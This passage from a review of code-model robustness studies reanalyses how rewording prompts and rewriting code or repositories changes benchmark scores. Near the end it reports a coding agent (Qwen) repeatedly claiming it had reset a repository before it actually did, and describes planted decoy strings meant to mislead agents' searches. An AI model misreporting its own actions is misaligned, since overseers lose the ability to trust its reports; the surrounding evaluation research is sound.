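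DeepSeek scores 78.0% on the best paraphrased variant of each problem, compared with 68.0% on the originals. The paper treats this as evidence that one prompt per problem is an unfair test. But luck also raises a best-of-ten score. A task with a 50% chance of being solved on every wording would average about 74% on its highest-scoring variant.

### When a paraphrase leaves something out

One HumanEval problem is to return a string of the numbers from 0 "upto n inclusive". A paraphrase in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues changes this to "numbers from 0 to n". Without the word "inclusive", a Python programmer might well stop before `n`, as `range(n)` does. An example in the prompt still shows that `n` is included, since 5 gives `0 1 2 3 4 5`. Without the examples, the prompt would be ambiguous about whether to include `n`, and a failure wouldn't necessarily be the model's fault.

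The same paper has an example of the opposite mistake. Adding "Avoid the empty string" to another problem raised the number of correct programs from 3 to 6 out of 10. The paper presents this as a slight adjustment that preserves the meaning, but the new sentence states a requirement that the original only implied through an example.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, from April 2026, tests vaguer wording separately from missing requirements. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of `n` distinct positive integers in which no two add up to `k`. The vaguer version replaces "array" with "list" and "sum" with "total". The version with a missing requirement drops "distinct positive". Read literally, that version has no answer, because the list could contain negative numbers of any size.

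Even the vaguer versions sometimes lose information. In this study, "sort" can become "arrange", which doesn't specify an order, and the tool may remove type annotations. A drop in performance on these prompts is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a drop on exact paraphrases.

### Short and long problem statements

The study tested ten models once on each prompt. On HumanEval, vaguer wording lowered pass@1 by an average of 7.1 points, and removing one requirement lowered it by 11.8. On LiveCodeBench, the drops were only 0.2 and 0.9 points. HumanEval descriptions average 231 characters, while LiveCodeBench problems add a list of constraints, a description of the input format and several worked samples. The paper argues that LiveCodeBench's rewording affects models less because its problems repeat information, so a fact missing from one place often appears in another.

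This seems plausible, but with vaguer wording, the small net loss on LiveCodeBench hides 43 lost tasks and 41 gained ones for the average model. These are the results for the study's two reasoning models:

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | | |
| Solved originals lost | 13 of 158 (8%) | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Failed originals gained | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | |
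| Solved originals lost | 62 of 554 (11%) | 64 of 539 (12%) |
| Failed originals gained | 62 of 501 | 52 of 516 |

Both models lost a larger share of their solved tasks on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval. The net change on LiveCodeBench was small because the models had failed about half of the original problems and solved some of these after rewording. They had already solved almost all of the original HumanEval problems, so few gains could offset their losses there. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the changes between solved and failed are probably due to chance.

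#### Keeping the function name

Vaguer wording normally changes the function name as well as the docstring. To separate the two effects, the study also tested HumanEval prompts with a reworded docstring and the original name. These are the pass@1 scores for six of the ten models:

| Model | Original | Docstring reworded | Docstring and names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
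| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% | 41.5% | 45.1% |

Rewording the docstring lowered the ten models' average score by 3.9 points, and changing the names lowered it by another 3.2. The pattern differs greatly between models. Most of GPT-5-mini's loss came from the new docstring, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost points only when the names changed. CodeLlama-34B regained some of its lost points with the new names. One task is worth 0.6 points, so Claude's 7.3-point loss equals 12 tasks.

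### Rewordings that raise the pass rate

The April 2026 study looked for reasons why some reworded LiveCodeBench problems became easier. In one problem, a traveller exchanges money while passing through a series of countries. The model's program worked backwards through the exchanges and got 3 instead of 5. When the problem used the words "entities" and "resources" instead of countries and currency, the model worked forwards and got the right answer. The paper suggests that the word "currency" had triggered a memorised but unsuitable method.

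To rule out coincidence, the study cites 69 tasks that at least two models newly solved after the vaguer rewording. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 58 tasks would have improved in at least two models even if each model's gains had been scattered over the tasks at random. The number expected by chance would be higher if some tasks were so easy or so hard that their results never change.

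*SPARK*, by Taherkhani and colleagues, uses rewording deliberately to get more correct programs. A model writes solutions and tests for the original prompt and for its rewordings. SPARK then runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass the same tests. Each group's score is the number of solutions in it times the number of tests they pass, and SPARK picks its answer from the group with the highest score. An older method, CodeT, does the same with several solutions to the original prompt alone. This makes it a useful control for the effect of extra tries. These are the LiveCodeBench results:

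| Method | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 61.4% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| CodeT, no rewording | 66.6% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| SPARK, all 14 rewordings | 67.3% | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| SPARK, rewordings chosen on another benchmark | 66.7% | 59.3% | 65.8% |

For o4-mini, CodeT gained 5.2 points, compared with 5.9 for SPARK with all 14 rewordings. For Gemini, CodeT did better than SPARK did with all 14. Most of the improvement in these two models therefore came from writing several programs and choosing among them. DeepSeek-R1 gained more from rewording. Its score rose by 9.1 points when SPARK added only a version with a misleading function name, more than twice CodeT's gain. Taherkhani and colleagues think unfamiliar names can stop a model from recalling a ready-made solution. But putting asterisks around important phrases, which doesn't change the function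 name, also raised the score by 9.1 points.

SPARK's largest reported advantage over CodeT was 4.1 points, with Gemini on a different benchmark, BigCodeBench. CodeT did worse than the plain prompt there, and SPARK beat the plain prompt by only 0.6 points.

Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, combined four rewordings: paraphrasing, translating into another language, breaking the task into steps, and stating it through negation. On harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP, the combination raised pass@1 by 2 to 17 points across four models. Used alone, the rewordings often lowered scores. Negation lowered Qwen3-Coder from 76% to 35% on the HumanEval version, partly because it distorted the meaning, and translation lowered GPT-OSS from 60% to 45%. Since most of the rewordings were harmful alone, the results suggest that much of the combined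 gain came from extra tries. It's hard to know how much, because the paper doesn't explain how it turns programs from several rewordings into a single pass@1 result.

Rewording can also help by adding information. In one of Akhond and Uddin's examples, the original wording specifies a sum "for each integer in the list", and the model returned a list of sums. The step-by-step version ends by specifying the total, which the tests required, and the model solved the problem.

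Rewording can raise a model's score when the original problem is badly written. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reworded textbook problems without changing their inputs or answers. DeepSeek-V4-pro scored 3.7 points higher on the new versions, which the paper attributes to their cleaner prose. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) makes use of this sensitivity to wording by searching for rules that turn failing prompts into successful ones.

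The original prompt is one wording among many, and it may be unusually easy or hard for a particular model. A change in score after rewording therefore doesn't by itself show that the original score was too high or too low. But if a model reliably solves one prompt and reliably fails another that contains the same information, the model has a defect, whichever prompt came first.

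## Rewritten code that the model must trace, repair or translate

An ordinary prompt for a new function contains almost no code to rewrite, so ReCode had to add half of a solution. When a model works on an existing program, the prompt contains that program, so every rewrite changes what the model receives. In output prediction, the model is given a function and an input and predicts what the function returns. In repair, it is given a function with a bug and writes a corrected version. In translation, it converts a program to another language, and in equivalence checking, it predicts whether two programs always behave the same.

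The rewrites are also easier to check because the program is complete. For output prediction, it is enough to run the rewritten program once on the given input. If it still returns the same value, a wrong answer is the model's mistake, even if the two programs differ on other inputs.

### The same rewrites on two tasks

Guan and colleagues had ten models from 2024 predict outputs on CRUXEval and translate Python programs into Java. The programs to translate came from TransCoder and from Avatar and CodeNet, two sets in the benchmark Code Lingua. The models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of StarCoder2. Each model answered every item five times.

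The table gives the average drop in pass@1 over the ten models, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The number of rewritten programs is in parentheses.

| Rewrite | CRUXEval (800) | Avatar (250) | CodeNet (200) | TransCoder (568) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names such as `var1` | 4.6 (785) | 2.0 (131) | 1.9 (150) | 8.1 (568) |
| Random names | 4.3 (785) | 1.6 (131) | 3.1 (150) | 8.1 (568) |
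| Constants unfolded | 16.3 (455) | 18.6 (239) | 17.1 (169) | 13.6 (546) |
| `for` changed to `while` | 5.3 (306) | 13.8 (181) | 14.3 (100) | 11.7 (349) |
| Always-true condition added | 2.0 (374) | 7.5 (191) | 2.4 (134) | 12.7 (396) |
| Loops, constants and random names | 18.9 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 33.9 |
| Conditions, constants and `var1` names | 13.5 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Conditions, loops and constants | 12.7 | 31.7 | 34.8 | 25.9 |

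Most of these drops compare scores on different sets of programs. The original score covers the whole benchmark, but the score for a rewrite covers only the programs that the tool could change. On CRUXEval, the figure for loops compares 306 programs that contain loops with all 800. Programs with loops are probably harder even before they are rewritten. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as whether to repeat a loop. The average accuracy of 14 models was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. Part of the 5.3-point drop would therefore appear even if switching the loops did not lower accuracy.

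The results for unfolded constants are more reliable, at least for translation, because the tool could change most of the programs. Even in the worst case for this comparison, where the models solved every program that the tool left out, the average drop would be 12 points on TransCoder, 13 on CodeNet and 17 on Avatar.

The tool unfolds constants throughout a program, so `i += 1` can become `i += (66 + -65)`. DeepSeek V3 translated the original version of one Avatar program correctly, including the extra line needed to correct the sign of remainders, which can be negative in Java where Python's would be positive. When it translated the variant, it left out that line and switched to a number type too small for the program's products.

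#### Changed rankings and higher scores

On CodeNet, the larger Qwen2.5-Coder models scored higher on the original programs, with 92.7% for the 32B model, 86.3% for the 14B and 84.1% for the 7B. The order reversed after rewrites that combined conditions, constants and `var1` names, with 63.7% for the 32B model, 69.9% for the 14B and 73.6% for the 7B. After rewrites that combined loops, constants and random names, the 14B model led the 32B by only 0.7 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 56 programs, so that lead amounts to two answers out of 280. Guan and colleagues suspect that memorized programs inflated some of the original scores, and they tested the effect of memorization separately by training a model on CRUXEval.

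Some scores rose after a rewrite. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the StarCoder2 models, which were not trained to follow instructions and so gave more erratic answers. This can't explain the results on Avatar, where `var1` names raised the scores of five models, none of them StarCoder2. GPT-4o mini gained 9.7 points. The tool had renamed only 131 of the 250 programs, and those may have been easier. On TransCoder, where it renamed every program, all ten models lost points with both kinds of names.

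### Predicting outputs

A model can predict a program's output correctly without following the code, especially if the answer is `True`, `False` or a small number. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to explain their predictions for 479 programs from LiveCodeBench. Experts then labelled each explanation that accompanied a correct answer three times, without knowing which model had written it.

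| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The experts may have been too lenient. After a wrong answer, most of the models got feedback that it was wrong and could try again. In one published example, GraniteCode was asked whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". It answered `True` and, after the feedback, switched to `False`, the only other possible answer. The paper presents the second answer as soundly reasoned, but the model's explanation gives the first letters of the two words as "an" instead of "aa". In another example, Llama 3.2 listed six points on a line but gave the total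 as seven. The total was correct because the list was missing a point, and the paper calls this reasoning sound too.

#### Drops that may come from the scoring

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also tested five rewrites: renaming, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, `while` loops in place of `for` loops, and loops with the last pass or two written out separately. This last rewrite, a form of unrolling, seemed to lower scores sharply. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of what programs do.

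The large drops for loops and branches may come from how the rewrites were scored. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score on LiveCodeBench, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%, and between 25% and 32% on CRUXEval. Weak and strong models would probably not lose about the same share if unrolling made programs harder to follow. They would if the tool could unroll a loop in only about 30% of the programs and the score counted all the others as failures. The paper doesn't give the number of programs that each rewrite applied to, so the drops are poor evidence of fragility.

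Renaming raised the scores of eight of the nine models on both benchmarks, by up to 14 points. The scoring may also explain this. Each program had up to two variants per rewrite, and the published figure is the percentage of distinct programs with a correct prediction. If one correct variant was enough, renaming gave the models a second chance at any program with two variants.

#### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval

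Spiess and colleagues found much smaller losses for Gemini on the same benchmark. Their syntax rewrites swapped operands, branches or loop types, or inserted dead code. For renaming, they drew common names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program. They ran the rewritten programs on the original inputs to make sure the outputs hadn't changed. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

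| Model | Original | Syntax rewritten | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.2's loss of 23 points on the rewritten programs is hard to interpret as evidence of fragility, because its score fell about as far in another experiment in the paper that changed only the prompt. Spiess and colleagues kept the original programs but added a few lines telling the model to pay attention to types and to errors that the program might raise. The score fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, and false predictions of an error explain only a small part of this drop. When the researchers kept the original prompt but gave each program new inputs, GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%.

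GPT-5.2 scored 99% when the program, the input and the prompt were all in their published form, and about 20 points lower when any one of them was changed. It may have memorized the answers. Rewriting the program lowered the score no more than changing the prompt did. With another prompt, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured 86.0% on the original CRUXEval programs and 87.0% after renaming.

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro lost less, but their losses are easier to attribute to the rewrites because both models kept their scores when the prompt or the inputs changed. GPT-5 Nano lost 9 points when the syntax changed, which is decent evidence that the rewritten programs were harder for it. Oddly, this small model did better than GPT-5.2 on rewritten code. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing a model may make it less prone to overfitting. But they ran each model with its default settings, so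 the two models may also have differed in how long they reasoned before answering.

### Translating with and without declared types

Java requires a declared type for each parameter, while Python doesn't. This may be why renaming cost the models more on TransCoder than on CRUXEval, where the prompt includes the actual input. One TransCoder function repeats a string:

```python
def repeat(s, n):
    s1 = s
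    for i in range(1, n):
        s += s1
    return s
```

When translating a Python function, Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared the variable `s` as a string. Guan and colleagues then switched the loop, unfolded the constants and gave the variables random names, so that `s` became `api`. Llama declared the renamed variable as a list of integers. The function would also work on numbers or lists, so the name `s` was the best clue to the type, and a programmer who saw only the renamed version would also have to guess.

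C functions declare their types, so a translator doesn't need names to determine them. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (December 2025) tested 51 kinds of rewrite on a system that uses GPT-4o mini to translate C into Rust. Of the 50 test files, 30 came from a company's internal automotive code, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The rewrites changed comments, indentation, names, loops, conditions and how the code was divided into functions.

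The system compiles each translation and then runs the C and Rust versions on many generated inputs to look for differences. If it finds an error, it sends the details back to the model, which can try up to four more times. On the original files, pass@5 was 0.69 without feedback, 0.78 with one round and 0.79 with up to four.

Without feedback, the average pass@5 across random sets of rewrites was about 0.01 lower than on the originals. Feedback essentially eliminated this small loss. The rewrite that did clearly worse than the others used a language model to move blocks of code into separate functions, which may have made the control flow harder to translate, according to the paper.

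The small average change again hides losses and gains on individual files. In random sets of 20 variants, scoring each file by its worst variant gave a far lower result than scoring it by its best. Choosing the best variant also raised pass@5 by up to 9% compared with the originals. The system can check its own translations, so it could choose the best variant in this way, but running 20 variants also gives the model many more attempts.

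GPT-4o mini isn't robust to every rewrite. In Guan and colleagues' tests, it scored 18 points lower on both Avatar and CodeNet when they replaced constants with equivalent expressions, such as `66 + -65` for 1. Programmers would rarely write such expressions, whereas the rewrites in the C-to-Rust study were chosen because they might plausibly occur in real code.

### Repairing bugs in Java

For HEJ-Robust, Rabbi and Yang applied eight rewrites to short Java functions, each with an inserted bug. They told the models which line was faulty and counted a repair as successful if at least one of ten patches passed the tests. The table shows the range of relative changes in Pass@10 across five models. It leaves out one rewrite, which applied to only seven bugs.

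| Rewrite | Buggy functions | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Local variable renamed | 100 | −51% to −57% |
| `try`/`catch` added | 114 | −10% to −43% |
| Sides of `==` or `!=` swapped | 603 | −7% to −14% |
| Loop type switched | 142 | −5% to −17% |
| Method renamed | 149 | −3% to −8% |
| Log statement added | 173 | −10% to +2% |
| Parameter renamed | 162 | −6% to +5% |

The models solved few tasks to begin with, so the drops look much smaller in percentage points. Renaming a local variable lowered the published scores by 8 to 12.5 points, for example from 24.8% to 12.3%. All five models belong to the PLBART and CodeT5 families, which date from 2021, so their results are weak evidence of how a model from 2026 would do.

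The published percentages also seem to contain an arithmetic error. A model that fixes one, two or three of seven bugs should score 14.3%, 28.6% or 42.9%, but the paper gives 12.5%, 22.2% and 30.0%. These equal 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, the results of dividing the number of fixed bugs by the total number of bugs plus the number fixed. The scores for local variables fit the same formula. If the paper used this formula, the models fixed between 17 and 33 of the 100 original functions and between 7 and 14 of the renamed ones. The relative drop would then be 58% to 63%, slightly larger than the published one.

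Rabbi and Yang chose new names for local variables and parameters in the same way, so it is unclear why local variables should matter so much more. Their suggested explanation, that the models rely on naming patterns learned in training, would apply to parameters too. A fault in the renamed functions could also explain the gap. Running the human-written patches on those functions would show whether the functions can still pass the tests.

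The `try`/`catch` rewrite has a clearer problem. The paper's example puts the line `int r = f(s);` inside a `try` block and leaves the `catch` block empty. In Java, `r` then exists only inside the `try` block, so any line after the block that uses it won't compile. The empty `catch` also hides errors that the original function would have raised. Some of the drop for this rewrite may therefore come from variants that no patch to the faulty line could fix.

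### Writing assertions for hardware

Hardware engineers write assertions, statements about a circuit's behavior that a tool can check automatically. Aditi gave two models hardware designs made up largely of nested conditions like these:

```text
if (a) x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

The second assignment happens only if `a` is false and `b` is true, so its assertion needs the condition `!a && b`. To write that condition, the model must track every branch before the assignment.

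Adding redundant parentheses, as in `((a) && (b))`, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy from 69.8% to 58.6%. The model got 45 of its 206 previously correct assertions wrong and 12 previously wrong ones right. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite fell from 53.9% to 49.8%, getting 43 of its 159 previously correct assertions wrong and 31 previously wrong ones right. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 40 designs. The 95% interval for Qwen's drop runs from 2 to 21 percentage points, and the interval for DeepSeek's includes zero.

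Reversing the order of conditions, so that `a && b && c` became `c && b && a`, did less damage. Qwen got 10% of its previously correct assertions wrong and DeepSeek 16%, although DeepSeek's overall accuracy rose by 5 points.

Aditi read 30 of the assertions that had changed from right to wrong under the three rewrites. In 28 of them the model had made a real mistake, usually in the logic, such as leaving out the requirement that an earlier branch's condition be false. In the other two it had merged several assertions into one, against the instructions. Aditi didn't determine why parentheses matter. They make the grouping more explicit, so if they have any effect, they should help a reader. Both models are small, and Aditi ran them in compressed form on a laptop-class chip.

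### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the benchmark CETBench from solutions to programming-contest problems. They take a pair of programs and apply one to five edits. Every edit preserves behavior in half of the cases, while in the rest at least one changes it, for example by negating an `if` condition without swapping the branches. The model must decide whether the two programs always give the same output.

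The clearest results come from pairs that started out as two identical copies. The table shows how often each model answered correctly:

| Model | Identical copies | After harmless rewrites | After an edit that changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99.0% | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
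| GPT-5-nano | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |

Despite the paper's title, meaning-preserving rewrites lowered the scores of five of the six models by 3 points or less. The large drops came from edits that changed what the program does. The smaller models classified programs that looked alike as equivalent. This error also comes from relying on surface form, but it is the opposite of the error in the other tasks, where a model treats equivalent programs as different.

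DeepSeek-Coder's 99.5% means very little, because the model labeled at least 97% of pairs equivalent even when the two programs solved different problems.

GPT-5.1 lost the most from harmless rewrites. It also rejected 43% to 50% of the unedited pairs in which two different programs solved the same problem. Some of these rejections may be justified. Oza and colleagues' prompt asked about *any* input and left out the problem description, but contest solutions only have to work for the inputs that the problem allows. Two correct solutions can therefore differ on, say, an empty list that the problem rules out. The test pairs also came from only eight easy problems, so the results may depend on a few unusual programs.

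### Which rewrites hurt in more than one task

The evidence of harm across tasks is strongest for unfolded constants. In Guan and colleagues' study, they caused the largest average drop of any single rewrite on all four sets of programs, though none of the other studies tested them on their own. The size of the drop in translation is surprising, because a model can copy `7 - 2` into Java unchanged, just as GPT-4o and the other models that Sarker and colleagues tested could often copy an unsimplified formula into a program. Perhaps dozens of unnecessary sums distract the model from other details, such as the sign of a remainder.

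Switching loops lowered scores in output prediction, repair and translation from Python, but probably by less than the headline figures. The drops of 12 to 14 points in translation come from comparing scores on programs with loops to scores on whole benchmarks. In repair, where the comparison used the same bugs, the published scores fell by only 1 to 4 points. Switching loops made little difference to GPT-4o mini's translations from C.

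The effect of renaming depends on what information the names provide. Most models lost only a few points when they were given the input and only had to trace the code. Names mattered more in translation from Python to Java, where they can indicate a type, and hardly at all in translation from C. Renaming local variables halved the success rate in Java repair, but this result is an outlier, and renaming parameters and methods had little effect on the same models.

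Redundant parentheses caused clear harm only in the hardware study, which was also the only one to test them separately. The model's main task in that study was to restate the conditions, so the rewrite changed the part of the code that the answer depended on. Always-true conditions are the nearest equivalent in the other studies. They lowered scores by an average of 2 points in output prediction and by between 2 and 13 points in translation, but these figures are not adjusted for the unequal sets of programs.

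## Coding agents on rewritten repositories

A model that predicts an output or translates a function receives the whole rewritten program in its prompt, but a coding agent receives only an issue and a set of tools, and has to find the relevant code itself. It usually searches the repository for words from the issue, opens a few files, edits one, runs some tests, and repeats these steps until it submits a patch.

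A coding agent often opens only a few of a repository's files, so most of the rewritten code may never reach the model. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which files agents opened while working on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the cases it resolved and at most three in 88.0%. An agent can also run the code to check its understanding and correct itself. But a rewrite can now also lead the agent's search to the wrong file, and one early mistake can affect dozens of later steps.

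### Random rewrites on 54 issues

Mahmud and colleagues published the most careful of these experiments in August 2026. Their sampler builds each variant from three of the 14 transformations. It applies them at random places in randomly chosen files, always including the files that the gold patch edits and never including test files. If a transformation plants decoys, the sampler also draws up to five keywords that a language model picked from the issue text.

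Suppose an issue is about the error message "invalid header". The sampler can then add an unused line to a function that has nothing to do with headers:

```python
def close(self):
    note = "invalid header"    # decoy, nothing reads it
    self.socket.close()
```

A search for the message now finds this function too. Another transformation splits strings, so the real message becomes `"invalid " + "header"` and the same search misses it. On average, the transformations targeted about 7% of a repository's lines, not counting the lines they added.

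The experiment used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of 731 issues. Four models worked on them: Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each model ran in two scaffolds. The simpler one, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and keeps everything in one growing history. OpenCode adds separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can pass parts of a task to subagents. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the original form of each issue 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for a total of 17,280 runs.

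Mahmud and colleagues picked only issues that Opus had solved in their original form. This avoids wasting runs on hopeless issues, but it slightly biases the comparison towards showing a fall in performance, at least for Opus, because issues that happen to be easier for Opus in their original form are more likely to be included.

#### How far success fell

The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations (a configuration is one model in one scaffold on one benchmark). The 95% interval excluded zero in six of them. The three rises were all smaller than one percentage point. These are the averages over the four models:

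| Scaffold | Benchmark | Resolve rate, original | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 |

Opus had the largest drop, 6.7 points, in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The other three models in that group lost about 0.3 points on average.

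Results for single issues are much less certain. The 95% interval for the change in resolve rate excluded zero in only 14 of 432 comparisons, and about 22 could do so by chance alone. But the resolve rate fell in 144 comparisons and rose in 79, with no change in the rest. If the rewrites had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. So the rewrites lowered the resolve rate overall, though it's hard to say for which issues.

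Three issues account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point fall. Opus lost 50 points on one from Element, a chat program, and 40 and 35 points on two from Open Library, an online book catalogue. It lost an average of about 2 points on the other 23 issues.

The Element result is odd because the tool rewrites only Python files and Element is written mainly in TypeScript. The issue qualified because the repository contains at least one Python file. The rewrites probably didn't touch the code that Opus had to fix, so it's unclear how they could have halved its chances. A 50-point gap between two sets of 20 runs is rare, but with 432 comparisons one such gap could well be luck. Leaving the issue out would reduce the average fall from 6.7 to about 5 points.

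Some resolve rates also rose sharply. On an issue from the plotting library seaborn, MiniMax's rate rose by 55 points in OpenCode, and Qwen's rose by 35 points in mini-SWE-agent.

#### Whether some models are more robust

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the smallest loss of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest loss in one scaffold and the smallest in the other. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase, not of the model alone.

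The advice not to trust a robustness figure from one scaffold in another is sound, but noise would also make the rankings change. With 20 runs per condition, each average fall has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so two equally robust models could easily differ by 2 points or more. Qwen's change of 5.3 points between scaffolds is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the largest of eight such comparisons. The claim that the simpler scaffold is more robust is less certain, because it is based on gaps of only 0.5 and 1.8 points.

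The ordinary ranking, by share of issues resolved, stayed the same in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, only two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

#### Higher costs

The rewrites raised costs even where success rates barely changed. The cost comparison includes only runs that resolved the issue, so long failures can't distort it. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly at all in mini-SWE-agent.

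The number of steps rose by less, at most 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In 13 of the 16 configurations, the model took in more text per step. Some of this increase is unavoidable because many of the transformations make files longer, so it is not entirely a sign of confusion.

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps on the variants than on the originals but wrote more than twice as much text per step. This happened on all 28 issues, even those whose variants change only a few files, but hardly happened on SWE-bench Pro. Because the shift is so uniform, I suspect it comes from an unnoticed difference between the two sets of runs rather than from the rewrites, though the settings were reportedly identical.

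#### How agents went wrong

Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs closely. They chose most of the runs because something unusual had happened, such as a large fall or a jump in cost, so these show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

The decoys worked as intended in at least one case. When Opus searched for a keyword from an Open Library issue, the results were padded with planted strings, which misled it. On qutebrowser, a web browser, MiniMax avoided the core files that contained strange code and looked for the same information elsewhere, which took longer.

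Some agents noticed the rewrites and removed them. In one run on qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the commit history, saw that the latest commit had added the odd code, and restored the earlier version, so it fixed the issue in the original program. Qwen decided to do the same on Matplotlib, but reported several times that it had reset the repository before it actually did. On qutebrowser, Opus instead worked out that the complicated conditions were always true and tidied them up in its patch, which took time and added edits that could have introduced new mistakes. On the Requests library, however, Opus repeatedly read rewritten code and never remarked on it.

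Kimi made a different kind of mistake on pytest. A test failed after it wrote a patch, and the code involved contained a log message that the tool had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string, reasoned that it hadn't made that change, and submitted its incorrect patch. Running tests helps an agent only if it interprets the results correctly, and unfamiliar code gives it another possible explanation for a failure.

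The erratic results on at least one issue had little to do with the rewrites. The issue, from the forum program NodeBB, required a change that breaks an existing test, but the instructions prohibited changing any tests. Three models went back and forth between the two requirements. In a successful run, the agent saw the same test fail and left its patch unchanged.

### New names for a whole repository

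SchrodingerRepo, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, produced larger falls. It has four levels of change: rewording the issue, replacing the repository's own names, reordering definitions within files, and having a model rewrite the code near the bug. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent. Each worked on three differently transformed versions of every issue, and the scores are averages over the three. Three models attempted all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 issues that models seemed most likely to have memorised. The table gives pass@1:

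| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four levels together, the models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. New names alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels combined, and they accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost. Only GPT-5.4-mini lost much more when the other changes were added. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, perhaps because an agent can check an unclear sentence against the code.

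The agents also took more actions on the rewritten repositories. The average number rose from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek and from 51 to 92 for Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek read about three and a half times as much text.

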